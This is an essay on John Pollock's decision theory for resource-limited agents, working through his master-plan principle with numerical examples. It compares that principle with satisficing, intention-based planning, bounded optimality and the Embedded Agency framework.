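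Pollock makes a better reply to a different proposal. The best plan for a small problem may not be part of the best plan for a larger one. Suppose the only charger is beside office 2, and going there from office 1 lowers the plan's value by 3. Office 1 followed by recharging is then worth 12, while office 2 followed by recharging is still worth 13. So the robot should go to office 1 if it considers only the document, but to office 2 if it also considers the battery. We could keep widening the problem, and there is no obvious place to stop before it includes everything the robot will ever care about.

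### Universal plans

An agent could try to adopt a universal plan, which prescribes what to do in every situation for the rest of the agent's existence. Nobody can enlarge such a plan, and any two of them differ somewhere, so the agent can follow only one. It then makes sense to choose the best. Savage considered this idea but rejected it because the world is too complex. Pollock repeats the calculation he uses against preference rankings. With only 300 two-valued properties, a universal plan has to prescribe an action for each of 2^300 situations.

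The number alone does not settle the matter. In Pollock's puzzle about the greasy blocks, an agent could reach more than 10^744 states of knowledge, yet people solve it easily because, as Pollock explains, they only need to think about the states their chosen plan could lead to. He also grants that general rules might cover large classes of situations in the real world, but thinks it preposterous that a real agent could find a universal plan in this way. Unlike someone facing the blocks, a rover does not start out knowing the rules.

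His other argument, which does not depend on counting situations, is that an agent reasoning about a complex world never finishes drawing all the relevant conclusions. It may go on finding better plans without limit, in which case there is no best one. Even if there is a best plan and the agent has found it, the agent cannot know this while its reasoning is unfinished. But it has to act at some point, so it must use the best plan it has found so far. Pollock has no objection to optimizing in what he calls toy problems, where a designer can fix the relevant actions and goals in advance. He thinks a mail-delivery robot might work this way.

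### The master plan

Pollock instead proposes locally global planning. An agent has a master plan that merges all the local plans it has adopted but not yet carried out. This plan is far smaller than a universal plan. Thirty local plans with ten instructions each make a master plan of 300 instructions, while a universal plan covering the same conditions would need 2^300.

The agent judges a new local plan by the difference it would make to the master plan. A lavish dinner is worth less to someone who also plans to enter a pie-eating contest just beforehand. A new plan can also ruin an old one, and the new plan's expected utility, calculated in isolation, would not include that loss. So Pollock first considers the rule that an agent should add a plan whenever this raises the expected utility of the master plan.

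That rule is still too simple. A driver who learns of a cheaper petrol station should replace the old plan for buying petrol, since the tank needs filling only once. The owner of the truck needs to remove one plan and add two. Pollock therefore lets a change C remove any number of local plans and add any number. If M is the current master plan and MΔC is the master plan after the change, it is rational to make the change if and only if

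expected-utility(MΔC) > expected-utility(M)

An agent that follows this principle runs through a loop:

1. Start with an empty master plan.
2. Propose a change.
3. Estimate how much the change would add to the expected utility of the master plan.
4. Make the change if the amount is positive.
5. Return to step 2.

The loop has no last step. When the time comes to act, the agent acts on the master plan it has.

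Suppose the owner of the truck thinks of the joint trip first. The empty plan is worth 0 and the joint trip 75, so the agent adopts it. It then considers three changes:

| Change | New value of the master plan | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Add a separate trip for the gold | 70 | −5 |
| Replace the joint trip with a gold trip | 45 | −30 |
| Replace the joint trip with a gold trip and a silver trip | 90 | +15 |

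Only the last change is an improvement, which is why the principle has to allow changes to several plans at once.

The principle also lets the office robot adopt a plan even when a bigger rival plan is better, and switch to the rival later. In the original version of the case, a robot that plans to visit office 1 may switch to visiting office 2 with recharging, which raises the plan's value from 10 to 13. It may then switch back to office 1 and keep the recharging, which raises the value to 15.

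### Four assumptions behind the loop

An agent cannot propose changes at random, because infinitely many are possible. Pollock thinks the loop is feasible if four assumptions usually hold.

Pollock first assumes that the agent's rough local plans will normally have positive expected utility, because the agent builds them backwards from goals. It starts with something valuable, asks what would bring it about, and continues until it reaches conditions that already hold. It can also plan for goals it may acquire later. A traveller in tiger country who has not met a tiger can still treat escaping from one as a goal, and multiply its value by the chance of an encounter. If escape would be worth 1,000 and the chance is 1%, a gun that is sure to work is worth carrying as long as the disutility of carrying it is less than 10.

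The second assumption matters most. Unless the agent has reason to think otherwise, it may assume that the expected utility of two merged plans is the sum of their separate expected utilities. It can then evaluate a new plan on its own and add the result, without recalculating the expected utility of the whole master plan. Pollock bases this on two defaults from his accounts of probability and value. An agent may presume that further facts leave a probability unchanged, and that a state of affairs has the same value in any context. He adds that if values varied with context too often, decision-theoretic reasoning would be impossible. But this only shows how much the agent needs the assumption, which may still be false. Plans are also more likely to interfere with each other than the features of a situation are, because all of an agent's plans draw on the same time, money and energy.

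Pollock's third assumption is that feasible reasoning will uncover the exceptions. The agent searches its master plan for anything that would change a probability or value the new plan relies on. Pollock admits that it remains to be seen whether an agent can do this efficiently. Shared resources might make it hard. Suppose a rover's battery holds 10 units and each of three plans uses 4. The rover can complete any two of the plans, but not all three. It will miss this conflict if it only compares plans in pairs, so it also has to track the total demand on its battery.

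Finally, he assumes that small repairs will often remove a conflict. The simplest repair is to fix the order of the steps. Suppose the office robot's battery is so low that delivering to office 1 and recharging are together worth only 9 if it delivers first, but 15 if it recharges first. A merged plan that leaves the order open counts as worth 9, and adding an instruction to recharge first raises its value to 15. The agent can also add a step that protects the threatened goal. If no repair works, it has to give up one of the plans.

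### How much of this did OSCAR do?

A working program would have been a good test of these assumptions, but Pollock had not finished one when he published the theory. In *Against Optimality* he says he is "not yet ready to implement", because the theory needs more work, including a full account of how an agent selects the changes it considers.

In *OSCAR* (2007), Pollock reports that he had built a simpler planner inside OSCAR. It worked backwards from goals by reasoning defeasibly about plans, but did not weigh probabilities and values. He calls it "not particularly impressive" and roughly equivalent to UCPOP, a planning program from the early 1990s, though he thinks it showed that the approach was feasible in principle. At the time, he was designing and implementing a planner that would use probabilities and values. His 2008 overview, which has the same main title, lists reasoning about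 perception, causes and probabilities among OSCAR's existing abilities, and describes decision-theoretic planning as work in progress. OSCAR is therefore evidence that a machine can reason defeasibly, but not that locally global planning works.

### Why not optimize among the options in view?

One critic of the book would keep optimization but apply it only to salient options, the ones that stand out to the agent, so that the agent does not have to survey every possible plan. This proposal also avoids a weakness in Pollock's principle. Suppose the owner of the truck has no plan yet, has thought of both the joint trip and the two separate trips, and has to decide now. Either plan would improve on the empty master plan, so the principle as stated permits either one. An agent that optimizes among the options it has thought of will choose the two separate trips.

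Pollock could easily accept this correction. He already holds that the better of two local plans is the one that adds more to the master plan, so he could require the agent to make the best change it has considered. The critic recommends that decision theory adopt some of the book's ideas about settling for improvements when full optimization is unrealistic. The two therefore disagree little about what an agent should do at the moment of choice.

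The two views differ more about what happens before the choice. A robot that has thought only of office 1, and of office 2 with recharging, will choose office 2 with recharging if it optimizes between them. It needs a further rule to make it look for office 1 with recharging. Pollock's loop keeps the robot looking, and his account of planning from goals partly explains how options come to mind. Someone who prefers to optimize among salient options still needs to explain what keeps the robot looking and how it comes up with options.

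Another objection is that Pollock's agent thinks carefully about local plans but gives the overall direction of its life much less scrutiny. A student might choose the best available course every term and still end up in a career she dislikes. Even if each part of the procedure uses the agent's resources efficiently, the whole may not. Pollock can reply that the principle also allows large changes, such as leaving a career, and that he never promised the best possible division of effort. He accepts that different planning methods may suit different agents. But he still needs to give some reason to think that his division of effort works better than the obvious alternatives, and without a working planner he has no results to support that claim.

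Complicated routines are also easier to get wrong. Suppose an elaborate planning routine gives a result worth 15 when the agent follows it correctly, but the agent slips 30% of the time and then loses 10. The routine is worth 0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 10 = 7.5 on average, so a cruder one that reliably gives 9 is better. Pollock could answer that he is describing how a well-designed agent works, and that people estimate values with fast, automatic routines rather than by following his formulas. The loop also gives the agent a chance to catch an error before it acts. These replies reduce the problem but don't remove it. A tendency to slip is one of an agent's cognitive limitations, so a comparison of planning routines has to include their error rates as well as their demands on time and memory.

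### Can gradual improvement get stuck?

In the truck case, an agent that has adopted the joint trip and changes only one plan at a time will stay at 75, because every such change makes things worse. If it had thought of the gold trip first, it would have gone from 0 to 45, and then to 90 by adding the silver trip. So the result can depend on the order in which the agent thinks of plans.

Whenever a better master plan exists, Pollock's principle supports replacing the current one with it, so the principle itself does not leave an agent stuck with a worse plan. But Pollock also insists that real agents have to leave most of the master plan intact, because planning everything afresh would take too long. In practice, then, an agent can get stuck if the change it needs is too large for it to find. With 30 local plans in place, there are 435 pairs it could remove, 142,506 groups of five, and over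 a billion groups of all sizes, and it also has to find replacements for the plans it removes.

Pollock suggests letting conflicts between plans guide the search. After thinking of a separate trip for the gold, the agent notices that this trip duplicates part of the joint trip. It provisionally removes the joint trip, sees that the silver now has no transport, and plans a silver trip as well. It evaluates the whole change only after planning both trips, and finds a gain of 15. This method works if the agent keeps going when the change is half finished and looks like a loss of 30. Pollock gives no rule for how long to persist with a change that looks bad.

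Further thought can correct an unlucky start only if the agent has time. If the agent has to leave as soon as it has thought of the joint trip, it gets 75, while another agent with the same information and values gets 90 because it thought of the gold trip first. Pollock can accept this, since he judges a decision by the reasoning the agent has completed when it has to act. But the principle assesses only the changes an agent considers. An agent that spent its whole life making trivial improvements would satisfy it, even if the agent could have found something far better with a little more imagination.

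## How does the book compare with other theories of limited agents?

Pollock's principle specifies which changes would improve an agent's master plan, but not how long the agent should keep looking for them. A limited agent can't consider everything, and thinking takes time. Other theories of limited agents differ from Pollock's mainly in how they handle these two facts.

### Stopping at good enough

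In 1955 Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, proposed to replace the "global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that real organisms have the information and computing capacity to carry out (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). His solution was satisficing, in which the agent sets a threshold, looks at options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a person looking for the best flat would have to value every flat on the market and estimate her chance of getting each, while a satisficer only has to compare the flat in front of her with her threshold. On a common reading of Simon, satisficing is the proper standard of rational choice, not a second-best substitute for optimizing.

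Pollock acknowledges that his view resembles Simon's satisficing, but points out that his agent has no threshold above zero and keeps replacing good plans with better ones. He objects that satisficing "would have us remain content with the original". Suppose an agent looking for a flat can view flats worth 3, 6 and 9, in that order. A satisficer with a threshold of 5 rejects the first, takes the second and never sees the third. Pollock's agent plans to rent the first, then changes its plan to the second and later the third, as long as it hasn't signed a lease. If the search has to end after one viewing, Pollock's agent gets a flat worth 3 and the satisficer gets nothing. Simon allowed thresholds to rise and fall with experience, which makes the difference smaller.

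Simon's rule does tell the agent when to stop, but it works well only if the threshold is well chosen. Suppose the values of flats are spread evenly between 0 and 10 and each viewing costs 0.2. If the best flat so far is worth *t* and is still available, one more viewing will improve on it by (10 − *t*)²/20 on average. This equals the cost when *t* is 8, so the flat hunter should stop at the first flat worth at least 8. If a viewing costs 0.8, the right threshold is 6. But to work this out she has to know how the values are distributed, and Simon wanted a rule that didn't require that sort of information. The encyclopedia raises the same worry, that setting a good threshold may be as hard as optimizing.

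Pollock's agent could get the same result by treating each viewing as a small plan, worth adopting only while the expected gain exceeds the cost. The gap in his theory is that his principle doesn't account for the time and effort the agent puts into thinking.

### Letting old plans limit new thinking

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) proposes that an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions should use its existing plans to save thought. (This is the computer scientist Martha Pollack, not John Pollock.) Once the agent intends to read a certain book today, it has a definite problem to solve, such as whether to go to the library or the bookshop. A filter also removes options that conflict with its plans before the agent weighs them. For example, if the agent intends to pay for the book in cash, it won't consider spending all its cash on lunch.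 The filter saves effort only if checking for conflicts is easier than weighing the options, so it may have to be crude and make some mistakes.

An agent also sometimes has to reconsider its plans, so a second mechanism lets through certain options that conflict with them. The paper's example is Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie sets out to fix a faulty screen and takes a new picture tube, expecting the old one to have burned out.

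| What Rosie finds | Does it reconsider? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is off | Yes | Rosie turns it up and saves a tube |
| The old tube is repairable | Yes | Repair is slightly better, but the gain doesn't cover the time spent deciding |
| The old tube is repairable but won't last | Yes | Rosie keeps its plan and has wasted the time |
| There is a spare tube, worse than Rosie's | No | Rosie loses nothing |
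| The spare is slightly better and easy to assess | No | Rosie misses a worthwhile gain |
| The spare is slightly better, but assessing it would disrupt other work | No | Rosie does better by carrying on |

No design can get all six cases right. To reconsider only when this would lead to a worthwhile change, Rosie would need to know the result in advance, and then it could switch without reconsidering. The designer can only choose which mistakes will be more common. Rosie should usually stop and think about an alternative to replacing a tube if tubes are expensive, but it should usually carry on if the only question is which of two similar tubes to use.

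Pollock, in *Planning Agents*, places OSCAR in the same family of architectures. He also agrees that plans should leave details open. For example, he doesn't plan where to put his feet when he goes to the kitchen to make espresso. Pollock (2000), in *Locally Global Planning*, adds that a less detailed plan may be more likely to succeed. If there are three routes across town and each is open 80% of the time, independently of the others, a plan that names one route has an 80% chance of working, while a plan that leaves the route open has a 99.2% chance.

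The two theories differ in how much they protect an existing plan. Bratman and colleagues treat having a plan as a reason not to examine alternatives, while Pollock treats a conflicting plan as just a possible replacement. Suppose that in the last case in the table Rosie's own tube is worth 20 and the spare 21, and that comparing them delays the next job, which loses 3 in value. Under Pollock's principle, switching to the spare is rational, because 21 is more than 20. But if Rosie stops to compare them, it ends up with 18 rather than 20.

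Pollock could reply that comparing the tubes is an action, and a bad one, since it loses 3 and gains 1. But working that out also takes time, and so does deciding whether to work it out. At some point the agent has to think, or stop thinking, without first calculating whether it should.

### Choosing the best program

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, discuss a similar difficulty. An agent might try to find the best combination of thinking and acting for each decision, but they point out that choosing what to compute is often harder than the original problem. They propose to optimize the agent's program instead, which is the designer's job. Let L be the set of programs that a machine M can run, and let V(*l*, M, E) be the average value of what happens when M runs program *l* in environments of kind E. The machine is bounded-optimal if it runs the program

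*l*_opt = argmax V(*l*, M, E), for *l* in L

which means the program in L with the highest value.

Their example is a small computer playing tournament chess against grandmasters. No program lets it find the best move every time before the clock runs out. But a memory of 8 megabytes has 2^26 bits, so it can hold only 2^(2^26) different programs, and at least one of them will have the best average results. Since the clock runs while the program thinks, those results already reflect the time it spends thinking.

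Pollock's argument that there may be no optimal plan doesn't apply here. An agent can always add another errand to a plan, but only a finite number of programs can fit in a fixed memory, so one of them must be at least as good as any other. His objection about feasibility still has some force, because there are far too many programs to search through. Russell and Subramanian prove their results for much simpler agents, such as a mail sorter that has to route each letter before the next one arrives. The sorter has several procedures for reading an address, each with a known running time *t* and a known average quality *q*. If each second of running time lowers the value of the result by *c*, the best program runs the procedure with the highest *q* − *ct*.

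Suppose a quick look takes 1 second and has a quality of 60, a careful reading takes 4 seconds and has a quality of 90, and a thorough analysis takes 10 seconds and has a quality of 95. If each second subtracts 2 from the quality, the net values are 58, 82 and 75, so the sorter should read carefully and then stop. If each second subtracts 15, the net values are 45, 30 and −55, so the sorter should take a quick look.

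Of these theories, bounded optimality gives the clearest answer about when to stop thinking, but it requires a designer who knows how long each procedure takes and how well it works. A rover on unfamiliar ground doesn't know how long it will need to find a better route, or whether there is one. Pollock describes how such an agent might plan, which the definition of bounded optimality does not, but the definition provides a test that his theory needs. If Pollock had finished his planner, one could run it and a satisficing program on the same machine, in the same environments, and compare their results, taking thinking time into account.

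Pollock's rule of acting on the best plans found so far is reasonable for a rover that must reach shelter by dusk, but it doesn't help when nothing forces a decision. Suppose a researcher's paper is worth 50 if she submits it tonight, 51 after another day's work, 51.5 after two days, and so on, with smaller gains each day. It is worth nothing until she submits it. Every evening, Pollock's rule supports a plan to polish the paper for one more day and then submit it, so she may never submit it. His formula evaluates a plan by what happens if she tries to carry it out, and doesn't include the chance that she will change the plan again tomorrow.

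### Agents among other agents

Hitchcock compares Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention theory with the 1995 version of OSCAR, which has beliefs, intentions, two kinds of liking and three kinds of desire (for goals, for the means to them and for acting now). He prefers OSCAR mainly because the likings let an agent criticize its own desires, as addicts do when they recognize that they would be better off without the desire for the drug. He also approves of OSCAR's fast automatic routines, like pulling a hand out of a flame, which reasoning can override when necessary.

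Hitchcock is less convinced by Pollock's view that a rational agent does what it most wants to do at the time. Someone who has to ration water may strongly want a drink and only weakly want to wait. Pollock assumes that good reasoning would weaken the desire to drink, but Hitchcock thinks overriding that desire would also be rational.

Hitchcock's larger criticisms are about how OSCAR relates to other people. He calls it solipsistic, because it has no provision for talking with other agents. He also calls it egoistic, because nothing in the model counts against a parent who doesn't care whether her baby is sick. Morally speaking, he writes, such an agent is "a monster". It is also unsocial, since it can't belong to a family, a company or any other group that makes decisions together. Hitchcock noted that the book's 2004 manuscript seemed to have the same strengths and weaknesses, but he did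 not evaluate the book itself.

The first of these gaps looks the easiest to fill, because an agent can treat what people tell it as evidence and treat speaking as another kind of action. Joint plans are harder to handle. Suppose two people agree to move a piano at noon, and one of them then thinks of something slightly better to do. Under Pollock's principle, she should abandon the plan unless she minds letting the other person down. If he knows this about her, he can't rely on her. Bratman's theory handles joint plans better, because people can rely on an agent that doesn't reconsider its plans for small gains.

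### Agents inside the world they reason about

An agent also has to reason about itself. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, contrast two imaginary agents. Alexei plays a video game. He affects it only through the controller, can hold every possible version of the game in his mind, and never has to think about himself because he isn't in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same kind of parts, and has no clear boundary where her actions pass from her into the world. Most formal theories of rational action describe agents like Alexei. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent, is an extreme case because it considers every computable environment, and no computer could run it. Demski and Garrabrant want a theory of agents like Emmy, which they call embedded agents.

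*Embedded Agency* does not cite Pollock, but its subject overlaps with his. Pollock's agent is also too small to hold a full model of its world, so it relies on defeasible reasoning. He also allows for actions that the agent may be unable to perform, which get little attention in *Embedded Agency*. His theory has much less to offer an agent that knows how it works.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the difficulty with an agent that knows its own program and must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice, takes the $5 if it can prove that this would bring more, and otherwise takes the $10. Suppose it proves the sentence "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0." Then it takes the $5, so the first half is true. The second half is also true, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition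 is always true. The agent can therefore prove that a proof of the sentence would make it true, and by a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, it can then prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, it finds the proof and takes the $5.

Using probabilities doesn't remove the problem. If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, it can't use the usual formula to calculate the probability of an outcome if it does, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Pollock has part of an answer, because his agent gets its probabilities from general facts, such as the fact that people who pick up a $10 note generally end up with $10, and these hold whatever this agent is about to do.

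But his strict definition of causal probability has a similar problem. It adds up the probabilities of all the complete pasts that the laws of nature allow to precede the action. If the agent is deterministic and knows its exact state, every past that leads to the choice it won't make has a probability of zero, so every outcome of that choice gets zero too. Pollock treats this definition as equivalent to his shorter formula, but the shorter formula leaves out facts about the agent's circuits that don't affect the outcome, and so gives the sensible answer in this case.

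An embedded agent may also be unsure of things that follow from what it already knows, such as the trillionth digit of pi. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this logical uncertainty, because it gives every such truth a probability of 1. If the agent starts with guesses and updates them as it proves things, its probabilities may swing back and forth forever. An agent that has to bet on the digit being 7 still needs a probability, and it could use the proportion of sevens among the digits already known, about one in ten. Pollock's probabilities obey the standard rules, under which the correct figure is 0 or 1, so he would have to explain why 0.1 is a good figure to act on.

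Finally, an embedded agent can alter itself or build a more capable successor, and it needs some reason to trust the result. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city but leaves the individual steps to her future self. This closely resembles Pollock's example of walking to the kitchen. His agent can estimate from experience how often it manages to fill in such details, but it has no such experience with a successor that reasons in new ways.

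Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways for this trust to go wrong. An agent falls into inconsistency if it trusts its future self because it trusts whatever its own reasoning proves. If it trusts its future self without any reason, it may put a task off forever, because it can always do the task later. The researcher who keeps polishing her paper makes the second mistake, and Pollock's principle doesn't correct it.

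### Can an ideal be a standard?

AIXI could never run, but Demski and Garrabrant don't count that against it as a theory. They imagine a programmer who complains that a theorist's model is too slow to use, and a theorist who replies that the model is meant to explain something that will also matter in faster programs. Defenders of ideal rationality can similarly answer Pollock that classical decision theory is a standard for judging decisions, not a procedure for making them.

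The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two arguments for this position. The first is that philosophers might begin with agents that have no limits and judge real ones by how close they come, just as physicists begin with models that leave out friction. The second, from Richard Feldman and Earl Conee, is that a standard can apply to someone who cannot meet it. For example, a mother's evidence may support the belief that her son committed a crime even if she is psychologically incapable of believing it.

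Pollock replies that people may use the word "rationality" for ideal agents if they like, but he can't see what a theory of ideal agents would be good for. His principle that a theory of how to decide can't require the impossible is a good argument against using the ideal as a procedure. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that is sure to choose the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. A player who imitated it by examining more and more lines would lose on time. But someone can accept all of this and still use the ideal as a standard for judging which move a player chose, rather than how she chose it.

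Pollock's stronger reply is that there may be no optimal plan to serve as the standard. The encyclopedia makes a similar point about marathons, where there may be no fastest possible runner. A stopwatch can still rank the runners, though, and in Pollock's theory the expected utility of master plans can still rank plans. In the truck example, two separate trips are better than one joint trip even if the driver has never thought of making two. So Pollock gives up the optimum as a standard but keeps a measure that applies to plans the agent hasn't considered. A defender of ideal standards can use that measure to criticize the driver's plan and still agree with Pollock that a driver who had no time to find a better one did nothing irrational.

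### The bet against Markov decision processes

In 2000, Pollock criticised the common practice in AI of modelling planning problems as Markov decision processes. Such a model lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the chance that an action will lead from one state to another, and the value of each state. The planner then looks for a policy that assigns the best action to every state. Pollock objected, as he did to universal plans, that there would be far too many states. Researchers hoped to reduce the number by grouping similar states together, but he was "betting that this approach will never be successful for even moderately complex environments".

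Pollock's own proposal was also far beyond the technology of the time. He imagined an agent with 1,000 local plans of ten steps each, for a master plan of 10,000 steps. BLACKBOX, one of the best planners then available, had found a 105-step plan in a world with 10^16 states, about as many as 53 yes-or-no facts can describe. Pollock expected his agent to handle the larger plan because it would make its local plans separately.

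The prediction has held up as a claim about listing every state, but not as a claim that the whole approach would fail. A neural network can learn to choose actions in states it has never met, without a list of them. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far more than Pollock's 2^300 states, and in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by combining trained networks with a search forward from the current position. Pollock could have called Go a toy problem because its rules and goal are fixed, but that objection doesn't apply to today's language-model agents, which work on real software projects. Developers train these agents partly by reinforcement learning, a method that usually treats the task as a Markov decision process. Yet their planning looks a good deal like what Pollock described. They commonly write a short plan in words, carry out a step, look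 at the result and revise the plan if something went wrong. They generally do this without calculating expected utilities or keeping a single master plan for everything they will ever do.
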